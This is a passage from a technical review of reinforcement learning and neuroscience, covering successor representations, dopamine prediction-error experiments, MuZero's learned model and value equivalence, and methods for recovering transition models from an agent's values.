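Because M depends on the agent's policy, how an animal explores a maze before finding any food should affect its later learning. A study by Karn and Munn supports this. They let one group of rats explore until they reached the place where food would later appear, and removed another group from the maze after a similar time, wherever they were. The first group later learned the route to the food faster, and both groups learned faster than rats with no earlier experience of the maze.

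Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, reproduced this kind of difference with a neural network that learned successor features. The network explored for 50 trials without reward, then had 50 trials with a reward at the goal. Exploration that ended at the future goal helped more than undirected exploration or exploration that ended somewhere else. However, in the simulations with a fixed end point, the network received extra replay of staying there, to mimic the time rats spent confined at that point. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra replay rather than the routes.

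Recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, offer more direct evidence. Many of its neurons are place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. The traditional view is that each cell marks the animal's current position, but under the predictive-map theory, from 2017, its firing rate reflects how soon and how often the animal can expect to visit the cell's preferred location. In the six-state example, the activity of the cell for state 5 would follow a column of M, with the cell firing at full strength in state 5, at 90% in state 3 and at 81% in state 1.

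Mayank Mehta and colleagues reported in 2000 that when a rat repeatedly runs in one direction along a track, a cell's place field, the region where it fires, stretches backwards, against the direction of travel. The successor representation explains this because, if the rat always runs to the right, only positions to the left of the cell's preferred location reliably predict a visit to it. A cell that signalled only distance from that location would fire equally on both sides. Measuring distance around obstacles can't explain the stretch either, though it can explain why place fields near a new barrier change more than those further away.

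Similar evidence exists outside physical space. When people watched sequences of abstract images, images with similar successors produced similar patterns of activity in the hippocampus. But the theory does not fit all the evidence. In a ring-shaped pool, rats had more place fields near a hidden platform, as the theory predicts if the rats linger there. The theory also predicts larger fields near the platform, but they were about the same size as elsewhere.

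These findings are evidence that the hippocampus encodes predictions about future states. They don't show that an animal uses those predictions to choose, or that it stores M rather than computing it from single transitions. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* (Tsurumi and Morita, 2025) addresses both gaps in a simulation. It uses a recurrent network, based on an earlier proposal, in which each neuron stands for a state and the connections store the one-step transition probabilities. The network receives an input for the current state and repeatedly passes activity along the connections, multiplying it by γ each time. In the six-state example, activity of 1 in neuron 1 would produce 0.9 in neuron 3 and then 0.81 in neuron 5. The final activity approximates a row of M.

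On a simulated grid without barriers, an actor-critic learner that received this activity as input to its policy learned faster than one that received only its current position, as measured by steps to the goal in each trial. Giving the activity to the critic, which estimates values, made less difference. This shows that a model-free learner can benefit from predictive inputs, but it doesn't establish that rats use them this way.

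After ordinary training, this network produces the same activity as a stored M would, so recordings made then can't distinguish a one-step model from a stored M. Suppose state 3 now leads to state 6 instead of state 5. The network can learn this by changing only the connections from neuron 3. The next time neuron 1 becomes active, 0.81 appears in neuron 6 instead of neuron 5, with no new experience of state 1. A stored M would still give the old pattern. To tell the two apart, researchers therefore need to record at the starting state after the animal has met the new transition further along the route, but before it has travelled the whole route again.

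## What dopamine recordings add

Hippocampal recordings give evidence about what an animal predicts, and dopamine recordings add evidence about how it may learn those predictions. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that midbrain neurons release into other regions, above all the striatum. For about thirty years it has been the clearest physical candidate for a model-free learning signal, so if the brain had a separate model-free system, dopamine would be the natural place to look for it. Evidence that dopamine also carries information about the structure of the environment therefore counts against a clean division between model-free and model-based systems.

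### The reward prediction error

Neuroscientists call the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), the reward prediction error. Suppose a reward is worth 10 and nothing follows it. If it arrives without warning, the error is 10. If the animal fully expects it, the error is 10 − 10 = 0, and if an expected reward fails to arrive, the error is 0 − 10 = −10. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine neurons in macaques followed this pattern closely. The neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, did not react to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward was missing. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) point out in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that this held for only 55 to 80% of the neurons in those experiments.

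Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. If a tone already predicts food, a rat learns little about a light that comes on with the tone, because the food no longer produces an error. Psychologists call this blocking. Steinberg and colleagues used optogenetics, a technique for controlling genetically modified neurons with light, to activate dopamine neurons in this situation, and the rats did learn about the added cue.

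The reward prediction error is a single number that measures how much better or worse things went than expected, but not what happened. A learner can use this number to adjust its values, but not to learn that a click precedes a tone.

### Sensory preconditioning

To find out whether dopamine carries more than value, researchers use a task called sensory preconditioning, which has three phases:

1. The rat hears two neutral sounds in succession, A and then B, without any reward. It also hears a control pair, C and then D.
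2. The rat hears B with food and D without food. It does not hear A or C.
3. The rat hears A and C alone, without food, and the experimenter measures how much time it spends at the food cup.

Suppose the food is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 1. In the first phase, V(A) stays at zero because there is no reward, as in Tolman's mazes without food. In the second phase, V(B) rises to 10, but V(A) does not change because A does not occur. A temporal-difference learner therefore treats A and C alike. A rat that goes to the food cup for A but not for C must have learned in the first phase, without reward, that A is paired with B.

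The order of the phases matters. If the rat first learns that B predicts food and then hears A followed by B, the error for A is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so A acquires value without any model. This reversed procedure, called second-order conditioning, is a useful control.

Success shows that the rat linked A with B, but not what form the link takes. A successor representation might be enough to produce it. After the first phase, its entry for B in row A is 0.9. If the learner counts the food as a reward for being in B, it values A at 9. If it treats the food as a separate state that follows B, row A has no entry for food, so A is still worth nothing.

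### Dopamine neurons and the unrewarded cue

Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, trained 14 rats on this task. The rats had electrodes in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region with many dopamine neurons. In the final phase, they spent more time at the food cup during A than during C. The researchers recorded 102 neurons in that phase and classified 52 as probable dopamine neurons by how they responded to B, a method earlier work had validated with optogenetics.

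In the first second of each sound, the 52 neurons fired more to B than to D (t = 4.40 with 51 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001), as the standard theory predicts. But they also fired more to A than to C (t = 5.02, p < 0.001), although the rats had never heard A together with food or with a sound that already predicted food. Neurons that distinguished B from D more strongly also tended to distinguish A from C more strongly (r = 0.63).

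The neurons also responded to C, perhaps because the rats had not heard it for days. That cannot explain the difference between A and C, since the rats had equal experience of both. A more serious limitation is that the test uses individual neurons, rather than rats, as its samples. Neurons from the same rat are not fully independent, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

*The expanding role of dopamine* (Doll and Daw, 2016), a commentary on these results, describes three ways A could come to predict reward. A might remind the rat of B during the final test, and B of food. Alternatively, B might have reminded the rat of A during the second phase, so that the food raised the value of both sounds. Or the rat might have replayed both pairs of events between phases and learned from the replay as if it were real experience. All three depend on the link between A and B. But in the second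 and third, A already has a cached value by the time of the test, so the dopamine neurons can respond to it without a model.

### Whether the cue has a value of its own

*Preconditioned cues have no value* (Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum, 2017) tested this by checking whether rats would work to hear A. Rats normally press a lever to turn on a cue that used to precede food, even after experimenters have made the food unattractive, so cached value is enough to support this behaviour.

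In the first experiment, 22 rats went through the first two phases of sensory preconditioning. They then had two levers for 30 minutes, one that turned on A for two seconds and one that turned on C. They rarely pressed either lever and showed no preference. In the next session, they pressed more for B than for D. Afterwards the rats went to the food cup more during A than during C, so they had learned the link between A and B.

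A second group of 15 rats had second-order conditioning, with the same sounds and the same number of pairings. These rats pressed for A about as readily as for B. This matches the calculation above, in which A has a cached value of 9 after second-order conditioning and zero after preconditioning. The order of the lever tests is therefore unlikely to explain the first result, because both groups worked for A and C before B and D.

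A failure to find lever pressing can't rule out a small cached value, but it makes reminding in the second phase and replay less plausible explanations of the neurons' response to A. Sharpe and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that the dopamine response might signal an error about sensory events rather than value of any kind, because if A made the rat think of food and what it was worth, that inferred value should have supported lever pressing too. But this doesn't explain why the neurons responded differently to A and C, since both sounds were equally unexpected at the test. Some information about B's later pairing with food must have reached the neurons.

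### Errors in predicting neutral cues

A more direct approach is to record dopamine in the first phase, when there is no reward to predict. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, did this in 14 rats, using a protein that glows when dopamine binds to it. They measured dopamine release in two parts of the striatum, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum, while the rats heard each pair of sounds 12 times.

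At first, all four sounds produced similar dopamine peaks. The peaks shrank with repetition, as expected if they reflected novelty. But the response to B and D, which always followed another sound, shrank faster and further than the response to A and C, which came without warning. This was true in both the nucleus accumbens (p = 0.0006) and the dorsomedial striatum (p = 0.004). When food arrived in the second phase, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens also showed the classic reward prediction error.

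Two further experiments in the nucleus accumbens tested other explanations. In five new rats, the researchers reversed the order of each pair after training, so that B came before A and D before C. The response to B and D returned at once, which rules out simple habituation to those sounds. In six more rats, they swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C. The response to the second sounds rose again, but more slowly, over the first three seconds.

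The exchange is more informative than the reversal because it also tests an account based on value. Suppose rats find any new sound mildly rewarding, worth 1 point. After training, they would expect 1 point after A and 1 point after C. Reversing the pairs would produce a prediction error, because a sound worth 1 point would arrive when the rats expected none. Exchanging B and D would produce no error, because the rats would still get the 1 point they expected. A response to the exchange therefore requires a prediction about which sound will follow.

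However, the evidence for this crucial result is thin. It comes from six rats, the effect on the second sounds was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers measured it in a time window suited to the slower response they had observed. The result also constrains the kind of error dopamine could signal. When D replaces B, the error is +1 for D and −1 for B, so a signal that added the two would be zero. Costa and colleagues therefore do not require the errors to have a sign.

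In the final test, six control rats went to the food cup more for A than for C, but dopamine release did not differ between the two in either region. This conflicts with the recordings by Sadacca and colleagues. In eight other rats, the researchers used a drug to silence the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, which animals need for this kind of inference. These rats no longer distinguished reliably between A and C at the food cup, and A produced less dopamine than C in the nucleus accumbens. Costa and colleagues infer that the similar responses to A and C in healthy rats have different causes, and that only the response to A depends on the link to B. They also mention that dopamine release does not always follow the firing of dopamine neurons, which might explain the conflict with the earlier study.

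### What dopamine might be doing

One reading is that dopamine trains a model. A learner can estimate the probability that B follows A by making the following change after each pairing:

P(B|A) ← P(B|A) + α [ 1 − P(B|A) ]

The term in brackets, the state prediction error, starts at 1. With a learning rate of 0.3, it falls to 0.7 after one pairing and to about 0.01 after twelve, much as the response to B declined in the recordings. The update has the same form as temporal-difference learning, so learning from prediction errors does not by itself show that a system is model-free.

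For dopamine to train a model, the signal must also affect learning. In earlier optogenetic experiments, activating dopamine neurons made rats learn a link between neutral sounds that blocking would otherwise have prevented, and suppressing the neurons weakened a link they would normally have learned. Costa and colleagues note that these experiments could not show whether dopamine carries the error or merely permits learning. Their recordings support the first possibility. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* addressed the objection that artificial dopamine might give the cues value. It measured value separately and found that the rats learned associations without any sign of cached value.

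Another reading is that dopamine trains longer-range predictions, like those of the successor representation. *Rethinking dopamine as generalized prediction error* (Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman, 2018) proposes that dopamine signals errors about sensory features as well as reward. Pairs of sounds can't distinguish this from training a one-step model, because the sequence ends at B, but a longer sequence could. Suppose a rat has learned that A leads to B and then learns separately that B now leads to a new sound, E. When it next hears A followed by B, a one-step learner has no error, since B still follows A, but a successor learner does, because its predictions from A do not yet include E.

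Dopamine may also signal an ordinary reward prediction error that is computed partly from a model's values. If a model supplies a value of 9 for A and zero for C, the standard formula gives a larger error when A begins. This would explain the responses of the neurons that Sadacca and colleagues recorded. Daw and colleagues' brain scans of people doing the two-step task also support this explanation, since activity in the striatum reflected both model-based and model-free values. Doll and Daw add that the usual dopamine circuit could learn to convert a remembered cue into an expected reward. The recurrent network trained by Wang and colleagues shows that the algorithm allows such a mixture, because an actor-critic learner can compute its error from values that depend on everything the network has inferred about the current episode. But this explanation can't account for errors about neutral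 sounds, because a model has no values to supply in the first phase.

Some researchers therefore want to replace the temporal-difference account. Dudhabhate and Costa separate findings that a modified theory could explain from those that need a new one. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The original theory did not predict this, but it can accommodate the rise if value increases more and more steeply near the goal. Dopamine also responds when the type of reward changes but its size does not, which fits a version of the theory with several value functions in parallel. Dudhabhate and Costa think such modifications can't explain learning without any reward. The alternatives they list are that dopamine signals salience, supports inference about causes, or reports prediction errors about features other than value. They expect the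 field either to improve the temporal-difference framework significantly or to abandon it.

Kauê Costa also led the 2025 recordings, so this review comes from one side of the dispute. *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* is more conservative. It agrees that the original theory is probably too simple, but argues that a suitably generalised prediction error can explain the rise before rewards, the responses to sensory and motor features and the influence on action. It accepts that some findings do not fit. Much of the disagreement is about how much the theory can change before it becomes a different one. The recordings favour adding to the reward prediction error over discarding it, since the same sites in the nucleus accumbens showed errors about both food and neutral sounds.

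### One brain and two algorithms

Even direct recordings do not show what an animal does with a signal. In the 2025 study, the control rats responded differently to A and C at the food cup, but the measured dopamine release did not differ measurably between the two, so the rats' behaviour can't have depended on a difference in overall release at those sites. In the lever experiment, rats used the link between A and B to decide when to check for food but not to decide which lever to press. Finding the link in the brain, or in one kind of behaviour, therefore doesn't establish that the animal uses it elsewhere.

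More generally, the two algorithms may not correspond to two parts of the brain. *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) argues that each algorithm is made up of smaller computations, some of which the two may share. Any learner that acts on values must identify the current state, work out what an outcome is worth and turn values into a choice. A planner must also learn transitions, keep its goal in mind and search. A drug or lesion that makes a rat fail outcome devaluation might have disrupted any of these steps, so the failure does not show that a model-free system has taken over.

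Collins and Cockburn also question whether behaviour that looks model-free has a single cause. Experiments that vary how much people must remember show that working memory contributes when people learn a simple choice within a few trials, even though a temporal-difference learner with a high learning rate will fit the data well. Habits also match model-free choice poorly. People who show more goal-directed behaviour in devaluation tests tend to show more model-based choice, but researchers have had trouble finding the corresponding relationship between habits and model-free choice.

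This is an argument against treating the two algorithms as separate brain systems. The mathematical distinction between them still holds, and the brain may still have more than one way of valuing actions. As described earlier, lesions in neighbouring parts of the striatum have opposite effects on whether rats adjust to devalued food. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* uses this finding to criticise explanations based only on Dyna, because a single set of Q-values can't easily be both sensitive and insensitive to devaluation. The lesions are evidence for at least two stores of value, but both could learn from dopamine, and the one that adjusts to devaluation could hold successor predictions rather than a one-step model.

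## Value equivalence and what MuZero's model captures

Researchers have to infer from behaviour and recordings whether an animal has a model at all. MuZero, the DeepMind program that van Seijen and colleagues tested with LoCA, by contrast has a component designed to serve as a model. It searches with this component before every move, but its training does not require the component to resemble the environment.

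### How MuZero works

MuZero's predecessor AlphaZero searched with rules that programmers had supplied. It used them to compute the position after each move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all of this with three functions that a neural network learns together:

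- The representation function h turns recent observations, such as screens or board positions, into a list of numbers called the hidden state: s⁰ = h(observations).
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

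Before each move, MuZero encodes the current observations and builds a tree of possible futures from the resulting hidden state. It repeats the following steps, 50 times per search in Atari games and 800 times in board games:

1. Starting at the root, it follows the most promising action at each hidden state already in the tree, until it reaches an action it has not yet tried there.
2. It applies g to that action to get a reward and a new hidden state, and applies f to the new state to get a policy and a value.
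3. It adds up the discounted rewards along the path and the discounted value at the end, and uses the total to update the average value Q of every action on the path.

"Most promising" means the action with the highest score

Q(s,a) + c · p(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where N(s) counts all the actions tried so far in that hidden state, N(s,a) counts the tries of action a, and c is about 1.25. Suppose the search has tried action A eight times, with an average value of 0.5, and action B once, with an average value of 0.6. If the policy p gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, A scores 0.79 and B scores 1.16, so the search tries B next. The policy therefore directs the search towards the agent's usual actions, but its influence on an action shrinks as the search tries that action more often. At the end, MuZero picks its real move with a probability based on how often the search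 tried each action at the root.

For training, the algorithm takes a stretch of a past game, encodes its first position and passes the actions that the agent really took through g for five steps. It then adjusts all three functions to reduce

loss = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(u, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(z, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(π, pᵏ) ] + c′‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted reward with the observed reward u. The second compares the predicted value with z, which is the final result in board games and the next few rewards plus a later value estimate in Atari. The third compares the predicted policy with π, the share of the search's tries that went to each action at that point in the game. The last term only keeps the network's weights θ small.

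No term in MuZero's training loss compares a hidden state with the next screen or its encoding. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". If a video game's scenery never affects the score, the network can discard it without making its predictions worse. Inside the search tree, MuZero also does not stop when a game is over and has no list of legal moves, so a search in Go may place a stone on an occupied point.

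Despite this freedom, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go and beat the best earlier model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari games.

### Models that give the same values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a theory of why such a model can be good enough. They argue that a model only needs to be right about the calculations an agent will perform with it. If an agent plans with values, those calculations are Bellman updates. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, let T_π v be the result of one Bellman update of v with the environment's true rewards and transitions. Let T̃_π v be the result of the same update with a learned model's rewards and transitions. The model is value equivalent to the environment, with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions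 𝒱, if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱

Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and can lead to three states, with values 1, 0.5 and 0. The true probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while a learned model gives 0.7, 0 and 0.3. The expected value of the next state is the same under both:

0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.7

0.7 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

An agent that plans with these values will give the action the same value under either model, even though the learned model assigns zero probability to a state that actually follows one time in five. Infinitely many models give this same value of 0.7, because the probabilities (0.7 − t/2, t, 0.3 − t/2) produce it for any t between 0 and 0.6.

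A second function may or may not narrow the choice:

| Numbers assigned to the three states | True probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Learned model (0.7, 0, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The second row adds no information because its numbers are twice those in the first row plus 1. The third row exposes the error because it is not a rescaled or shifted copy of the first. Only t = 0.2, which gives the true probabilities, fits both the first and third rows. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that adding a function to the set shrinks the class of equivalent models only if that function is not a weighted sum of functions already in the set.

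The policies in Π constrain the model in a similar way. If Π contains only the policy "always go left", the model can predict anything for going right. If it contains only the policy of going left or right with equal probability, the model must predict the average of the two outcomes correctly but could swap them. If it contains both "always go left" and "always go right", the model must be correct for each action separately, and adding more policies changes nothing. Grimm and colleagues show that, across the whole environment, as many policies as there are actions can be enough to constrain the model as much as all policies would.

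A small example shows how quickly a model loses its freedom to differ from the true environment as policies and functions are added. An environment with three states and two actions has six rows of three transition probabilities. Each row sums to 1, so there are 12 free numbers. If the rewards are known, each pair of a policy and a function gives one equation per state. One policy and one function leave nine free numbers, while two independent policies and two suitable functions give 12 equations and leave none. In general, Grimm and colleagues bound the remaining dimensions by S(SA − mk), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, m is the number of independent policies and k is the number of independent functions. The bound reaches zero when m = A and k = S, which leaves only the true model. The example needs one function fewer because the probabilities in each row sum to 1. Training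 one agent on many goals can also remove this freedom, since each goal brings its own values.

This collapse assumes that the agent can represent the true model. If it can't, no model will be exactly right for all policies and functions, and it matters which errors the training allows. Suppose the agent's model in the three-state example must give the first two states equal probability. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the probabilities that make the observed transitions most likely, here (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which give an expected value of 0.6. A value-equivalent model would use about (0.467, 0.467, 0.067), which fits the transitions less well but gives the correct value of 0.7.

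Grimm and colleagues found the same advantage in experiments. They fitted models of limited capacity to data from random behaviour in a grid of four rooms, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task. Policies computed from the value-equivalent models generally earned more reward than those computed from maximum-likelihood models, especially when capacity was very limited.

### Proper value equivalence

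Value equivalence for all functions is a stricter demand than planning needs, because most functions are not the values of any policy. In *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), the same group therefore require only that the model gives each policy its true values:

Ṽ_π(s) = V_π(s) for every state s and every π in Π

The second definition extends the first by comparing the results of k Bellman updates in a row instead of one, and letting k go to infinity. As k grows, the starting function matters less, because repeated updates converge on the policy's values. In the limit, the definition depends only on the choice of policies.

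Many models may be properly equivalent even when Π contains every possible policy. In the six-state example, one such model gives each state's whole value as an immediate reward and then ends the episode, so the reward is 8.1 in state 1, 9 in state 3 and so on. All six values are correct, and an agent planning with this model would rightly start in state 1, yet the model contains no transitions between states. It fails the original definition because if v assigns 0 to state 3, the true update for state 1 is 0.9 × 0 = 0, while the model still gives 8.1.

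Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gives all deterministic policies their correct values, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. Such a model may be wrong about anything that never affects reward, and even about things that do, if the errors cancel. In a grid of four rooms, they trained a model that gave every policy its correct value even though it moved the agent diagonally, which the real grid does not allow.

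The guarantee requires the model to be correct for every deterministic policy. Suppose an agent has always turned left for 5 points and has never found the 20 points on the right. A model that is correct for "always left" may value the right turn at zero, and planning with that model will never correct the mistake.

This limitation applies to MuZero. Grimm and colleagues analyse a simplified version of its loss, with squared errors and no policy term, and assume that errors in the values are reasonably smooth. They show that for some constant C,

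C × (expected MuZero loss) ≥ (proper value-equivalence error for π)²

where π is the policy that generated the data. Driving the loss to zero would therefore make the model's values correct for that one policy, which is far short of the guarantee. Grimm and colleagues accordingly stored some of MuZero's past policies and trained the model on their values too. This gave a small improvement in the median score over the 57 Atari games.

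In another respect, MuZero's loss requires more than correct values, because it also penalises errors in the predicted reward after each step. The model that predicts a reward of 8.1 in state 1 would therefore fail, since the observed reward there is zero. If the network correctly predicts every reward after every possible sequence of actions, it has learned a good deal about the environment. How much it learns in practice depends on which sequences appear in its data.

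### Testing the model on other policies

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured this directly. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then fed sequences of actions to each agent's model and to the real environment, and compared the total discounted rewards:

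error = | Σₖ γᵏ rₖ − Σₖ γᵏ r̂ₖ |

Here rₖ is the true reward after k further steps and r̂ₖ is the model's prediction. The sum leaves out MuZero's estimate of the value after the last step, so it tests the dynamics function rather than that estimate.

For the agents' own policies, the predictions were almost perfect over short horizons but got steadily worse over longer ones, even within the 10 steps (5 in Breakout) that the model was rolled forward during training. He et al. conclude that the models are not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced their data.

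They next tested every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task (2⁸ = 256 sequences, with two possible pushes per step) and every sequence of four actions in the other two tasks. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. One would expect this if the model learned mainly from skilled play. In the pole task, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays up, so a model that always predicted a reward of 1 would be nearly perfect for a good player but badly wrong for a sequence of pushes that topples the pole.

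A third experiment used models saved at one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In the pole and landing tasks, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. A search with such a model may therefore miss a better policy because the model doesn't assign it a high value. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for policies to earn noticeably different rewards. When He and colleagues extended the horizon to 50 steps, the errors grew much larger and the pattern became clearer.

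Finally, He and colleagues made the search rely on the model alone. They replaced the learned policy with equal probabilities for all actions, and the value estimates with random play inside the model. This search worked well in the pole task when it used the true simulator instead of the model. It did much worse there with the learned model, and failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. When they restored the learned policy, planning with the model improved on the policy alone in the pole and landing tasks, though much less than planning with the true simulator did. It brought no improvement in Breakout.

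Random play is a severe test because it produces the sequences that the model predicts worst. In normal use, the learned policy keeps the search near familiar behaviour. In the pole task, He and colleagues confirmed that the model was more accurate on the paths the search explored with the learned policy than on those it explored without the policy.

The results may not extend to board games. Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero's search in Go with AlphaZero's, which uses the real rules. MuZero performed about as well even when both had 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. Its model must therefore have remained useful in much larger searches than those it was trained with, although the learned policy and values also guided these searches.

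### What the hidden states retain

The reward errors do not show what the hidden states represent. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) plots them for Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task from the LoCA tests. In the true state space of position and speed, states of high and low value often lie side by side. A cart just fast enough to reach the top has a much higher value than one slightly too slow, which has to roll back. MuZero's hidden states strongly distort this space according to value. The hidden states that g predicts can also drift away from those that h produces from the real observations at the same steps.

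This drift violates Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's condition for a faithful model, but MuZero's loss doesn't penalise it as long as both hidden states yield the same rewards, values and policies. Some later versions of MuZero add a consistency term that penalises the drift.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder that turns hidden states back into boards or screens. They trained agents on 9 × 9 Go, on Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins, and on three Atari games. In the board games, the decoded positions stayed close to the real ones over many predicted steps, though they were blurry after 20. In Atari, predictions became much worse beyond the five steps used in training. The problem was greatest for small moving objects, and the decoder failed to show the ball in Breakout even when no steps were predicted.

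Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the agent, so the training itself pushed the hidden states to retain the picture. The clear Go boards therefore show what a MuZero network can represent and predict, but not that an ordinary MuZero agent does so. Their Breakout agents suggest that the picture matters little for play. Among the agents with a consistency term, the two with the weakest decoder training produced mostly incorrect pictures and scored 384 and 382 points. The two with stronger decoder training produced much better pictures and scored 359 each. (Weak decoder training may also have left the decoder itself worse at reading the hidden states.)

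They also examined how MuZero can play well with an inaccurate model. In Gomoku, some branches of the search tree placed stones on occupied points or continued after one side had won. The decoded boards were blurry, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps beyond the end of the game. In Go, averaging values over a path greatly reduced the errors, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Averaging didn't help in Pong, which suggests that the errors there mostly have the same sign. Very large searches improved play in the board games but made it worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

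### A model of the world or of the agent's prospects

Of the four claims, the claim that the agent plans is the hardest to establish for most trained agents, but MuZero's program code shows that it plans. Its search generates possible sequences of actions, evaluates their predicted consequences and picks a move based on the results. Changing the output of g for one action would change the values in the search tree and, if the change were large enough, the move. The code doesn't show how much the search contributes to MuZero's strength.

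The claims usually made first, that the transition function is encoded in the network or recoverable from its outputs, are doubtful. In the three-state example, nobody could recover the probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 from a predicted value of 0.7. The original MuZero could not represent the three outcomes separately, because its dynamics function is deterministic and produces a single hidden state for each action. The whole gamble would have to be one state with a value of 0.7. Richens and colleagues' definition requires approximately correct transition probabilities, so by that definition such a component isn't a world model, however well the agent plans with it.

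The case for calling MuZero's model a world model rests on its reward predictions. The reward that follows a given sequence of actions is a fact about the environment, whatever the agent would normally do. He and colleagues showed that the model can be wrong about this fact, so it meets Harding's requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent. The model's omissions don't disqualify it by themselves, since a map of an underground railway is still a map of the railway without the streets above. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that MuZero learns a world model. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that to a reinforcement learning researcher a model is a simulator one can call, and a search program can call g.

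But two of the three quantities MuZero predicts concern the agent itself. The policy output predicts which moves its search will favour, and the value output predicts how well it will do if it keeps playing as usual. The reward predictions are also least reliable for behaviour the agent would not choose. We should be able to use a world model to answer questions about other goals and other ways of acting. MuZero's model is not guaranteed to support this in general, and it did so poorly in the three tasks He and colleagues tested.

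Whether MuZero's model is better described as a model of the game or of the agent's prospects depends on the game. In Go, the position of a single stone can change who wins, so a network can hardly predict results and good moves across many positions without keeping track of most of the board. A model of the agent's prospects in Go therefore has to be largely a model of the game. In Breakout, the score depends on much less of the screen, and a skilled agent rarely produces the situations that would reveal the rest of the dynamics. MuZero's model of Breakout is better described as a model of the agent's prospects near its usual play.

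## Recovering a transition model from values or from a policy

Many transition functions, including those of value-equivalent models, fit the values for a single reward, but each additional goal the agent trains on narrows the set. With enough goals, only the true transition function fits all the values, and anyone who has the values can compute it. Other work recovers the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

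### Solving the Bellman equation for the transitions

Q-learning looks for Q-values that satisfy the Bellman equation in a fixed environment. Letcher and colleagues do the reverse: they hold the Q-values fixed and look for transitions that satisfy the equation. They let the reward depend on the goal g and on the state s′ in which the agent arrives, and define

M(s′,g) = r(s′,g) + γV(s′,g)

This is what arriving in s′ is worth to an agent with goal g. The Bellman equation then becomes

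Q(s,a,g) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) M(s′,g)

Somebody who has the agent's Q-values, its policy, the reward function and the discount factor knows every number in this equation except P. Each goal therefore gives one linear equation for the unknown probabilities. For all goals together, the equations are

MP = Q

where M has one row per goal and one column per state, P lists the probabilities of the next states after one particular action, and Q lists that action's Q-values for all the goals.

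In the three-state example, where arriving in the states was worth 1, 0.5 and 0, any probabilities of the form (0.7 − t/2, t, 0.3 − t/2) gave the same Q-value of 0.7 as the true ones, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Now give the agent a second goal, for which the same states are worth 0, 1 and 0.5. The Q-value for this goal is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, so

t + 0.5 × (0.3 − t/2) = 0.3

The only solution is t = 0.2, which gives the true probabilities.

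Letcher and colleagues solve such equations with a procedure they call P-learning. It starts from a guess, computes the Q-values that the guess implies, and corrects the guess in proportion to the mismatch:

P ← P − α Mᵀ(MP − Q)

An initial guess of 1/3 for each state implies Q-values of 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0.7 and 0.3. If α is 0.5, one update changes the guess to about (0.43, 0.28, 0.28), and further updates converge on (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). In large environments, a neural network replaces the list of probabilities, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce the squared mismatch.

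Tabular P-learning converges to the solution nearest its initial guess, so if the goals allow several solutions, the answer depends partly on that guess. Suppose the extractor has only the first goal and keeps the probabilities summing to 1. It ends at about (0.53, 0.33, 0.13) if it starts from equal probabilities, and at (0.7, 0, 0.3) if it starts from (0.2, 0, 0.8). Both answers give a Q-value of 0.7, but neither matches the true probabilities.

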